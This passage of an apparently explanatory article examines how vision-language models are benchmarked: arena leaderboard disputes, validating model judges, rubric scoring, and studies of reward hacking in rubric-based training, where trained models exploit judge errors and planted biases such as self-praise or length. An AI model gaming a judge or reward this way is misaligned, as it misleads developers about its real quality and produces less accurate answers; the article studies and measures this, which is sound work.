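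The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarizes one simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its detailed account gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread among the simulated models was chosen arbitrarily and determined the result. The objection is fair, since doubling the spread would double the gain. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

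Eleven points is still almost as large as the lead Claude Fable 5 had on the vision arena in August 2026. LMArena argues that the effect fades to zero as new users vote, which is true of the part due to luck. How quickly that part fades depends on whether the old votes still count. If luck makes a variant's rating 12 points too high after 3,000 votes and the variant then collects 2,000 new ones, a rating based on all 5,000 would still be about 7 points too high, while one based only on the new votes would not have this bias.

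If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the resulting model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The developer in the first example could still test ten equal variants and publish the winner without the label. Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules that would limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and require every private score to be published, so that readers could estimate how much luck had raised the winner's score.

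The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena points out that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that only a few companies knew about this option or used it. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and Singh and several of her co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

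### Training on what voters prefer

Private variants also give a developer more data. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received from the arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. A developer with many models in the arena sees more of these requests and can train on them before they are submitted again.

To estimate the benefit, they fine-tuned three copies of a text model with seven billion parameters on different shares of arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for text models, were 66.5%, 64.4%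 and 65.9%, respectively.

Training on arena data clearly helped on similar requests but did not improve exam knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the live arena. The objection is sound, but ArenaHard's makers advertise that its ranking closely matches the arena's. If training can double a model's win rate on ArenaHard without a similar gain among human voters, ArenaHard is a poor substitute for those voters.

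Chou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with images. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B Vision, an open model from Meta, on 100,000 VisionArena conversations with some of the strongest VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned a second copy on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older training set. The table also includes Meta's own version, fine-tuned on more than three million examples.

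| Fine-tuning data | MMMU | WV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 27.9 | 10.4 |
| VisionArena | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| Meta's own data | 50.7 | 47.2 |

The model trained on VisionArena data scored 46.5 points higher on WV-Bench than the one trained on LLaVA-Instruct, and 15.1 points higher on MMMU, the university-level exam. (The abstract gives the MMMU gain as 17 points.) The MMMU gain suggests that the model learned more than an attractive style from the conversations, since a program marks MMMU answers against a key. But the LLaVA-Instruct model scored only a little above random guessing among four options. It may have lost abilities during training or given answers in the wrong format. If so, part of the 15-point difference comes from problems that training on the VisionArena data avoided.

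The MMMU gain also doesn't show that the model's vision improved. Chou and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed and trained only the connecting network and the language model. Those parts can learn to use visual information better, but they can also learn facts, reasoning and answer formats. Models can answer many MMMU questions from the text alone, so running both fine-tuned models without the images would show how much of the gain depended on them.

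Compared with Meta's version, however, the VisionArena model is 9.7 points ahead on WV-Bench but 7.7 points behind on MMMU. It also beats Claude 3 Sonnet on WV-Bench, where Claude 3 Sonnet is the reference opponent and scores 50 by definition. On MMMU, Lu and colleagues list Claude 3 Sonnet at 53.1, ten points higher than the VisionArena model. A developer who looked only at WV-Bench would conclude that a small model trained on 100,000 conversations had overtaken a much stronger one.

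Several things could have raised the WV-Bench score without better vision. The training conversations resemble the benchmark's requests, which also came from people chatting with VLMs. GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers and is also the judge, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. Chou and colleagues checked four benchmarks for overlap with their training data and found close matches for fewer than 2% of the questions, but WV-Bench was not one of the four.

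The model in this experiment imitated good answers and never received a reward for winning votes. A developer who wants to train for votes directly can fit a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a number $r$. It learns from pairs in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, using the same logistic curve as the arena:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

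Here $x$ is the request with its image. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Unlike an arena rating, which describes a whole VLM, the reward scores a single answer, so it can be used millions of times in reinforcement learning without further human judgments.

The reward model will also learn the voters' biases. If longer captions win more often, it can give extra reward for length, and each training step then makes longer captions a little more likely. In an arena, voters only compare the answers the models already give, so length matters only as much as those answers differ in length. Training can keep making captions longer, so a mild preference among voters can become a strong tendency in the model.

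Subtracting the estimated effect of length from the reward would weaken the incentive to write longer answers, but the model could still learn to sound certain or to add details that voters never check. A developer can test for this by having people check answers from before and after training against the images. If the win rate rises but the number of false claims per answer does not fall, the model has learned to win more votes without describing images more accurately.

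## Checking a model used as a judge

A simple script can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but it can't tell whether a paragraph about a photograph is accurate. People can, but checking each answer takes time, and 20 models answering 1,000 open questions produce 20,000 answers. Benchmark designers therefore often use a judge model to grade them. Judge models make mistakes, so designers need to know which errors a judge misses before relying on its scores.

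### What the judge receives

Besides the question and the answer, a designer can give the judge four kinds of material:

| Material | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The image | The judge can check details that no reference answer mentions | It may misread the image |
| A reference answer | The judge needs less visual skill of its own | It may reject a valid alternative, or accept a false detail that the reference does not cover |
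| Criteria | The judge considers each quality the designer cares about | It may let one overall impression decide every criterion |
| A second answer | Differences between the answers stand out | It may favour one for its position or length, and both may be wrong |

Giving the judge the image helps most when the judge reads images more accurately than the model it grades, or at least makes different mistakes. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 charts and answers the other 80 correctly. The judge also misreads 20, including 12 that the model misread in the same way. It accepts those 12 wrong answers, rejects the other 8, and also rejects 8 right answers on charts that only the judge misread. The resulting score is 84%, close to the true 80%, although the judge missed 12 of the model's 20 errors.

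Models often share mistakes, so a judge that sees the image may easily misread it the same way as the model it grades, especially when both come from the same developer. *Chartography* avoids this problem by hiding the chart from the judge and relying on an expert's reading. A designer who shows the judge the image can first test it on the benchmark's own questions and compare its accuracy with that of the models it will grade.

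### Validating a judge step by step

1. Collect human verdicts on real answers from several models. At least two people should check each answer against the image.
2. Measure how often the judge agrees with people beyond what chance would produce, and compare this with how often people agree with one another.
3. Plant known errors in good answers, and make harmless changes to other copies.
4. If the judge compares two answers, swap their order.
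5. Remove the image, then replace it with an unrelated one.
6. Vary the length and style of answers without changing what they claim.

### When 90% agreement hides missed errors

In this invented example, people and a judge have marked the same 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept (900) | 880 | 20 |
| People reject (100) | 80 | 20 |

The judge agrees with people on 900 of 1,000 answers, or 90%, but it finds only 20 of the 100 wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer would also reach 90% agreement.

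Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. People accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 96%, so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.868. Kappa is then only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

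Missed errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If a second model gives wrong answers 20% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge scores the two models at 96.0% and 94.2%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 1.8. A designer should therefore report the share of wrong answers the judge catches and the share of right answers it rejects. The sample should contain enough wrong answers to measure the first share.

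A model judge's agreement with people can be compared with how well people agree with each other. For *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.718 for open-ended tasks and 0.805 for reasoning tasks.

### Planting errors in good answers

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones shows how often it is wrong on ordinary answers. To find out which kinds of mistake it overlooks, a designer can plant errors, knowing exactly what changed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build Focus, a test with more than 4,000 altered outputs. About half of the work concerns judges of generated images, and the other half, described here, starts from 600 questions about images.

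Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each question and then altered it, for example by changing a red car to a blue one or adding a statue to a park. Human reviewers separated the changes that introduced real errors from harmless ones, such as paraphrases. Four judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) then graded the answers in several ways.

With a plain prompt, when the judges graded one answer at a time, they gave the same score in 32–44% of cases after the answer was altered to include a real error. When they compared the original with the altered answer, they failed to rate the original as better in 13–23% of cases. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable method.

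Their results for harmless changes make that conclusion less certain. The figures below give the share of cases in which a change affected the judge's score or verdict. They are averages over the four judges, calculated from the published rates.

| Grading method | Real errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt | 60% | 54% |
| One answer, scored on named aspects | 72% | 67% |
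| Two answers, plain prompt | 84% | 85% |
| Two answers, compared on named aspects | 86% | 85% |
| One answer with a reference | 81% | 77% |

These judges reacted to the planted errors and the harmless changes at almost the same rate. A good judge would react to nearly all the errors and hardly any of the harmless changes. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers tends to prefer one even when they are equally good. Some harmless changes may also have made an answer slightly vaguer, which could justify preferring the original. Either way, choosing the original is weak evidence that the judge found the planted error.

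The three methods also define a missed error differently. When the judge scores a single answer, any change in the score counts as detecting the error, even a rise. When it scores several aspects, a change in any relevant aspect counts. If three aspect scores each had an independent 20% chance of changing for reasons unrelated to the error, at least one would change 49% of the time. When the judge has a reference, it misses an error only if it gives full marks, so a judge that took a point off every answer would be credited with catching every error.

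In the main test, the reference was also the original answer, so a judge could find the error by comparing wording. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a paraphrase, the share of errors that Gemini missed rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and the share that Qwen missed rose from 21.8% to 23.1%.

The judges also sometimes described an error in their written explanations but didn't lower the score, especially when grading single answers. A designer can look for such cases by reading the explanations alongside the scores, though Khan and colleagues found that counting them as detected errors improved the results only slightly.

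### Removing or replacing the image

A judge may approve an answer because it sounds plausible, without checking the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models for this and similar problems, using 1,804 samples. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine kinds of change.

Five of the changes should lower the score. They remove the image, the question or both, or replace the image or the question with an unrelated one. With $y$ for the first score and $\hat y$ for the second, the measure is the average of

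$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}$$

over all answers that first scored above 1. If an answer drops from 9 to 7 when the image turns black, the result is 2/8, or 0.25. A drop to 1 gives the maximum of 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 0.293 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
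| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| Average of all results | 0.287 | 0.516 |

At GPT-5.1's average rate, an answer that first scored 9 would still get about 6.6 with an unrelated picture. Replacing the question instead of the picture gave an average of 0.976 across the judges. Judges can detect that mismatch from the text alone, so they could evidently lower a score when they noticed a problem.

The other four changes should not affect the score. They alter the look of the image, add words to it, add a caption to the question, or attach an irrelevant picture to a text-only task. A second measure equals 1 if the score stays the same and is lower if the score rises or falls. The averages were between 0.835 and 0.905. Changing an 8 to a 7 gives 0.857, so scores typically moved by about a point. The average effect of a black image was larger, equivalent to lowering an 8 to a 6.

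A judge given no image might reasonably abstain. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three judges with an option to abstain, and excluded the abstentions from the results. They report that overall scores changed little. But for Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning, the average over the tests that removed an input fell from 0.377 to 0.176. This judge had probably abstained when it detected a missing input, and the new average excludes those successes. Counting them separately, as with refusals in a blind test, would be fairer.

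Instructions can improve a judge's performance. With a prompt that required the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn, the same Qwen model's average over all nine tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726. GPT-5 mini improved less, from 0.612 to 0.645, and LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for judging, barely improved.

### Seeing a detail and using it

A judge can accept a false description because it misread the image or because it failed to use what it saw. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave judges a correct answer and a copy with one visual detail changed. If a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they asked it a direct question about the image.

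| Judge | Chose correctly | Wrong, and failed the direct question | Wrong, but passed the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors came after it had answered the direct question correctly. The last column also counts errors where that correct answer was a lucky guess, so the true share of errors made despite reading the image correctly may be lower. Still, better visual perception alone would probably not fix these judges.

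Perception-Judge is the result of further training. Park and colleagues built about 3,000 training examples as follows:

1. Take a correct answer to a question about an image.
2. Make a copy with a changed visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, but keep the reasoning intact.
3. Make another copy with both a changed visual detail and damaged reasoning.
4. Ask the judge to rank the three answers.
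5. Reward it with 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly right orders, and 0 for the reverse.

The reward encourages the judge to check visual claims, but it depends only on the final ranking, so the judge might also learn to recognise traces that the editing left in the text. The tests behind the table can't rule this out because they used the same kind of edited answers as the training. Running the trained judge with black images would help show whether it relies on these traces.

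On ordinary answers, the improvement was modest. Leaving out ties, agreement with human choices between two answers rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for the Flex model and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a version based on Qwen3-VL-4B. When scoring single answers, the trained judges had lower mean correlations over 14 tasks than GPT-4o, at 0.350 and 0.381 against 0.439. Park and colleagues say that their judges match GPT-4o here, but they compare its plain mean with summary figures of 0.466 and 0.457 for their judges, which were calculated differently.

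### Order, length and the judge's own answers

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. A model whose answers always come first would then win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good model. Judging every pair in both orders removes this advantage from the average. The designer should also report how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped, because a judge that always picks the first answer would give each model a 50% win rate regardless of the quality of its answers.

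Lee and colleagues tested five judges by swapping the answers and found that some often changed their preference. Length affected the judges even more. They tended to prefer a longer version of an answer with the same meaning, much as human voters in the vision arena favoured longer captions. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that GPT-4.1 gave higher marks to longer critiques. Longer critiques may contain more useful points, so a clean test has to add words without adding information, for example by changing "The car is red" to "Looking at the picture, we can see that the car is red in colour". If the judge gives the second version a higher score, it is favouring length rather than content.

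Judges also tended to score their own answers higher than those of other models, and some of that difference may be deserved. The designer can compare the judge's marks with human marks on the same answers to see whether the judge overrates its own answers more than those of other models. In Focus, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the good answers and the altered ones, and as a judge it had the lowest rate of missed errors in pairwise comparison. Familiarity with its own writing may have helped.

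*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can also alter images to raise the score a judge gives.

### Ranking answers and scoring them

A judge may put answers in roughly the right order but give them unreliable marks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, measured the uncertainty in three judges' marks on 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of visual task. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. They used conformal prediction, which turns each mark into a range. In outline:

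1. Split the answers with human scores into two halves.
2. On the first half, learn to predict the human score from the probabilities the judge gives to the marks 1 to 5.
3. Choose ranges just wide enough to contain about 90% of the human scores.
4. Check on the second half that they still do.

A narrow range means that the judge's output predicts the human score precisely. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, the average width varied from 2.08 points on questions about the visual appeal of images to 3.50 on infographics, on a scale that spans only 4 points. On ChartQA, the width was 3.08, so a typical range might run from just under 2 to 5.

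ChartQA also had the highest correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, 0.507. WIT, a set based on Wikipedia images, had a correlation of only 0.164 but a narrower range of 2.38. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges can rank answers correctly while scoring them unreliably, and recommend pairwise comparison for tasks such as charts.

A correlation of 0.507 is moderate, however, and Kumar and colleagues did not test the judges on pairs. The spread of human scores could also explain part of the pattern. If people give nearly every answer a 4, the ranges will be narrow even with a poor judge, and the correlation will be low. The quality of the human scores matters too. On a captioning dataset with several annotators per caption, the same judge had a correlation of 0.906 and an average range width of 0.68, though the simpler task may also have helped.

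The judges' errors followed a clear pattern. They overrated bad answers and underrated excellent ones:

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4, 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |
| Average error over all answers | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Phi-4 shrinks a 4-point difference between the worst and best answers to less than 1 point, even though its average error is only 0.08. Some of this narrowing would occur even with a good judge, since a single annotator may have been too harsh on some answers scored 1 and too generous to some scored 5.

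Studies report very different results for pairwise judging because their pairs differ. In Focus, the two answers came from the same text and differed by a planted change, which made the change easier to spot. Answers from two different models can differ in every sentence, and both may contain errors. In Park and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o matched the human choice on 73.6% of such pairs, excluding ties. Zeng and colleagues found that judges had particular trouble choosing between medium-quality and high-quality answers.

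Whether a judge should compare answers or assess them one at a time depends on what the designer wants to know. To choose between two versions of a model, the designer can have the judge compare their answers in both orders. To report how many answers are accurate, the designer needs the judge to assess each one alone, preferably with a reference answer, because an answer can win a comparison and still be wrong.

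### Judging several criteria separately

When one answer is more complete and another contains fewer invented details, a judge should prefer the first for completeness and the second for accuracy. Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models as judges on 425 prompts, each with two answers and human verdicts on up to five criteria. They asked each model about one criterion at a time.

The best judge, o4-mini, matched the human verdict on 69.7% of individual criteria for open-ended tasks, but it matched on every criterion for only 32.8% of prompts. For reasoning tasks, the figures were 80.9% and 53.2%. Most of the drop comes from having several criteria per prompt. The open-ended prompts average 3.3 criteria, so a judge that is right 69.7% of the time, independently on each, would get them all right on about 30% of prompts.

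The scores also come from unusually hard cases. Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs of answers when three strong judges agreed on which was better, and mostly kept prompts where the criteria conflict. A judge would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

Cases where people prefer different answers on two criteria show whether a judge treats the criteria separately. A judge that guesses at random will match both human verdicts in 25% of these cases. On reasoning tasks, UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained on overall preferences, matched both in 13.2%, compared with 25.6% for the model it was built from. It probably favoured the same answer on both criteria too often. Yet its accuracy on visual grounding alone was 64.2%, up from 46.9% for the original model. A designer who wants separate scores for accuracy and clarity therefore needs to validate the judge on each, using answers that are good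 on one and poor on the other.

### How training amplifies a judge's errors

A judge's errors can cancel out in an evaluation and still mislead training. Suppose a judge scores answers 1.8 points too high if they mention an exact measurement, right or wrong, and 0.2 points too low otherwise. If 10% of answers contain a measurement, the errors average out to zero and the benchmark score looks accurate.

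Suppose a developer trains a model on this judge's scores. Answers with a measurement tend to score higher, so training makes them more common. Once 60% of answers contain a measurement, the judge overrates the model by 1 point on average, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

Training a model on a judge's scores amplifies mistakes that favour answers with a feature the model can reproduce. Random errors do less harm because they favour no particular kind of answer. The model can discover a favoured feature by trial and error even if nobody tested for it, and a small validation sample may contain too few examples to reveal it. A developer should therefore validate the judge again on answers the model writes after training.

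## Scoring with rubrics, and training against them

A rubric score combines a judge's verdicts on a list of criteria. It can mislead if the judge misapplies a criterion or the list leaves out something that matters. A developer who trains a model on these scores has to guard against both problems.

### Writing criteria for one image

*PerceptionRubrics* contains 1,038 images packed with detail, such as crowded scenes, web pages and charts. A VLM describes each image, and a judge checks the description against about ten criteria. On average, four are "must-right" criteria for essential facts, and six are "easy-wrong" criteria for details that models often miss or misreport. The designers produced them as follows:

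1. Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8 each describe the image. They then rank and rewrite the descriptions in up to two rounds.
2. If the three models cannot agree on the best description, the designers drop the image. If they agree, people check the description, which becomes the reference caption. These captions average 770 words.
3. Gemini-3-Pro takes three to five essential facts from the image and its caption.
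4. Gemini-3-Pro compares the reference caption with descriptions by other models and turns common or serious mistakes into further criteria.

The instructions for essential facts depend on the kind of image. For a photograph of a black Tesla Model 3 on a wet highway, the criteria require a vehicle, a road, and rain or a wet surface. They leave out the make and colour because a good short description might not mention them. For a screenshot, the wording of titles and buttons must match exactly.

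The easy-wrong criteria come from real mistakes. In the example that the designers gave Gemini-3-Pro, a black cat sits on a white refrigerator with a banana-shaped magnet. Other models reported a dog, a grey refrigerator and an apple-shaped magnet, which leads to four criteria:

- The description identifies the animal as a cat.
- It says that the refrigerator is white.
- It says that the magnet is shaped like a banana.
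- It does not mention a dog or an apple.

The instructions call for one fact per criterion, but the last of these criteria covers two mistakes, so a description that mentions both a dog and an apple fails it only once. The instructions also don't count gaps in general knowledge as mistakes, so a model that describes a video-game character as a girl with blonde hair loses no points for leaving out her name.

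Using models to write the reference captions may favour some of the models under test. The designers dropped the images on which the three models disagreed, which probably included some of the hardest. The remaining images may suit later models from the same developers. Models from Google and ByteDance take the top places, but ByteDance's Seed-1.8, which helped write the captions, scored 54.3%, below Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 61.6%. For another benchmark, the Modality Maturity Index, people wrote the criteria, which avoids this possible bias but takes more work.

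### Adding up the verdicts

The usual rule gives each criterion a weight and adds up the points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns $|w_k|$ points by avoiding it. An empty answer avoids every fault, so it can score above zero. With the weights from the earlier chart example (+3, +1 and −2), it would get 2 of 6 points, or 33%.

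A weighted sum also lets minor successes make up for a serious failure. Suppose a user asks a VLM to summarise a receipt. The rubric has one essential criterion of weight 5, the correct total, and five minor ones of weight 1 each, such as the date and the name of the shop. An answer with the wrong total that meets all five minor criteria scores 5 out of 10. If the designer requires the correct total for any credit, the same answer scores 0.

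*PerceptionRubrics* makes all its essential facts a condition, often called a gate:

$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i.$$

$G$ is 1 if the description meets every must-right criterion and 0 if it misses any. Each $e_i$ is 1 or 0 for one of the $m$ easy-wrong criteria. Meeting the essential facts earns no points of its own under this rule, so the results differ from those of a weighted sum with a condition:

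| Answer about the receipt | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with a condition | *PerceptionRubrics* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, all five minor criteria met | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Right total, no minor criteria met | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Right total, three minor criteria met | 80% | 80% | 60% |

A condition makes sense for the receipt, since a summary with the wrong total may be useless. It is harder to justify for a long description of a street scene that omits one of four main facts. A condition also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correctly stated essential facts, a description that states all four gets an undeserved zero about 8% of the time.

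### What the gate does to the scores

These are the results for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Essential facts met | Descriptions with every essential fact | Easy-wrong criteria met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.7% | 84.5% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 78.2% | 69.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.5% | 72.2% | 70.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.3% | 35.7% | 12.6% |

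The gate can change the models' ranking. Kimi-K2.6 met slightly more of the easy-wrong criteria than GPT-5.5 but ranked lower because more of its descriptions missed an essential fact.

*PerceptionRubrics* calls the difference between the first two columns a "reliability gap" and interprets it as a failure to perceive an image consistently. Most of the gap follows from requiring several facts at once. If Kimi-K2.6 got each essential fact right 91.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all of them (3.9 on average) right about 71% of the time, close to the actual 72.2%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 25% and the actual figure is 32.3%, so neither model does worse than independent errors would predict.

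The designers also found that models that covered the essential facts more completely did better on the fine details, and concluded that the details depend on the essentials. This pattern holds across models, but barely holds among descriptions by the same model. The published averages imply that Kimi-K2.6 met about 72% of the easy-wrong criteria in descriptions that passed the gate and 69% in those that failed it. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures are about 82% and 79%. The gate therefore gives zero to many descriptions whose details are nearly as accurate as those in passing descriptions.

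The designers compared the scores with human preferences for five models that also appear in the public vision arena. The five models rank in the same order on both, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But their scores are widely spread, from 12.6% for GPT-4o to 60.8% for GPT-5.4, so the order is fairly easy to reproduce.

### What a rubric leaves unmeasured

Suppose a VLM describes the cat picture like this: "A black cat is sitting on a white refrigerator. The door has a banana-shaped magnet and a child's drawing of a house." If the door has no drawing on it, the description still meets all four criteria despite the invented detail. A rubric can penalize only the mistakes its writer listed, and a model can make up far more details than anyone could list.

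The judge in *PerceptionRubrics* would not detect the invented drawing either. It is GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that receives the description and the criteria but not the image. The judge in the benchmark Humanity's Sixth Sense also doesn't receive the image or video by default. Both judges check only what the criteria cover.

Leaving out a listed detail lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. "A cat is sitting on a refrigerator" is accurate, but it fails the criteria for the refrigerator's colour and the magnet. A model can therefore improve its chances of a higher score by mentioning as many details as possible, including uncertain ones. For example, guessing the colour may earn a point that leaving it out would not.

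*PerceptionRubrics* reports little sign of a bias towards longer descriptions. The correlation between a description's length and its score was −0.08 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.17 for Kimi-K2.6. But each figure compares one model's descriptions of different images, and busy images probably lead to both longer descriptions and more mistakes. A better test would be to add details that may or may not be true to the same descriptions and score them again.

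### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains on rubric scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, on thousands of medical and scientific questions with their own rubrics. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against the rubric criteria in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive, did so in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

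Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of each.

To track hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had rejected at one checkpoint and accepted at the next, 25 training steps later. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

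| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This rate can rise even if the model is not getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the judge's random errors produce 30 false new credits at every checkpoint. If an early checkpoint also has 70 real improvements, the rate is 30%. If a later checkpoint has only 20 because the model is improving more slowly, the rate is 60%.

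Other measurements make real hacking the more likely explanation. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Under the same judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

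Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in similar proportions.

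A rubric writer can prevent some partial matches by splitting compound criteria. A judge may give full credit for "Names the red car and reads its number plate" when the response only names the car, so this should be two criteria.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

The panel also helped separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubrics. Its three models compared answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% without it.

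On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% depended on the judge checking that a statement was true or that the answer avoided a fault. During training, the model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

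Mahmoud and colleagues do not say what share of the damage came from each cause, but their results allow a rough estimate. In the medical runs, overall quality scored without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge, so using the strong judge avoided 58% of the loss. In the scientific runs, quality fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively, so using the strong judge avoided 81%. Missing criteria do not explain all of the remaining loss, because the strong judge also makes mistakes.

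The panel may also be wrong about the fall in accuracy, which people could check in a sample of the answers.

Consulting a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each question, and measure how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric. For each answer, they calculate

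$$\frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. The average is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, it followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. A developer could use that peak to decide when to stop. But the check compares the model with its own use of the rubric, so it would probably miss damage that the rubric itself encourages.

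### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the bias themselves. It uses two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores an answer by its rubric, and the other only looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

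$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. They trained Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and on medical questions from HealthBench. Each run had one of four planted preferences: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

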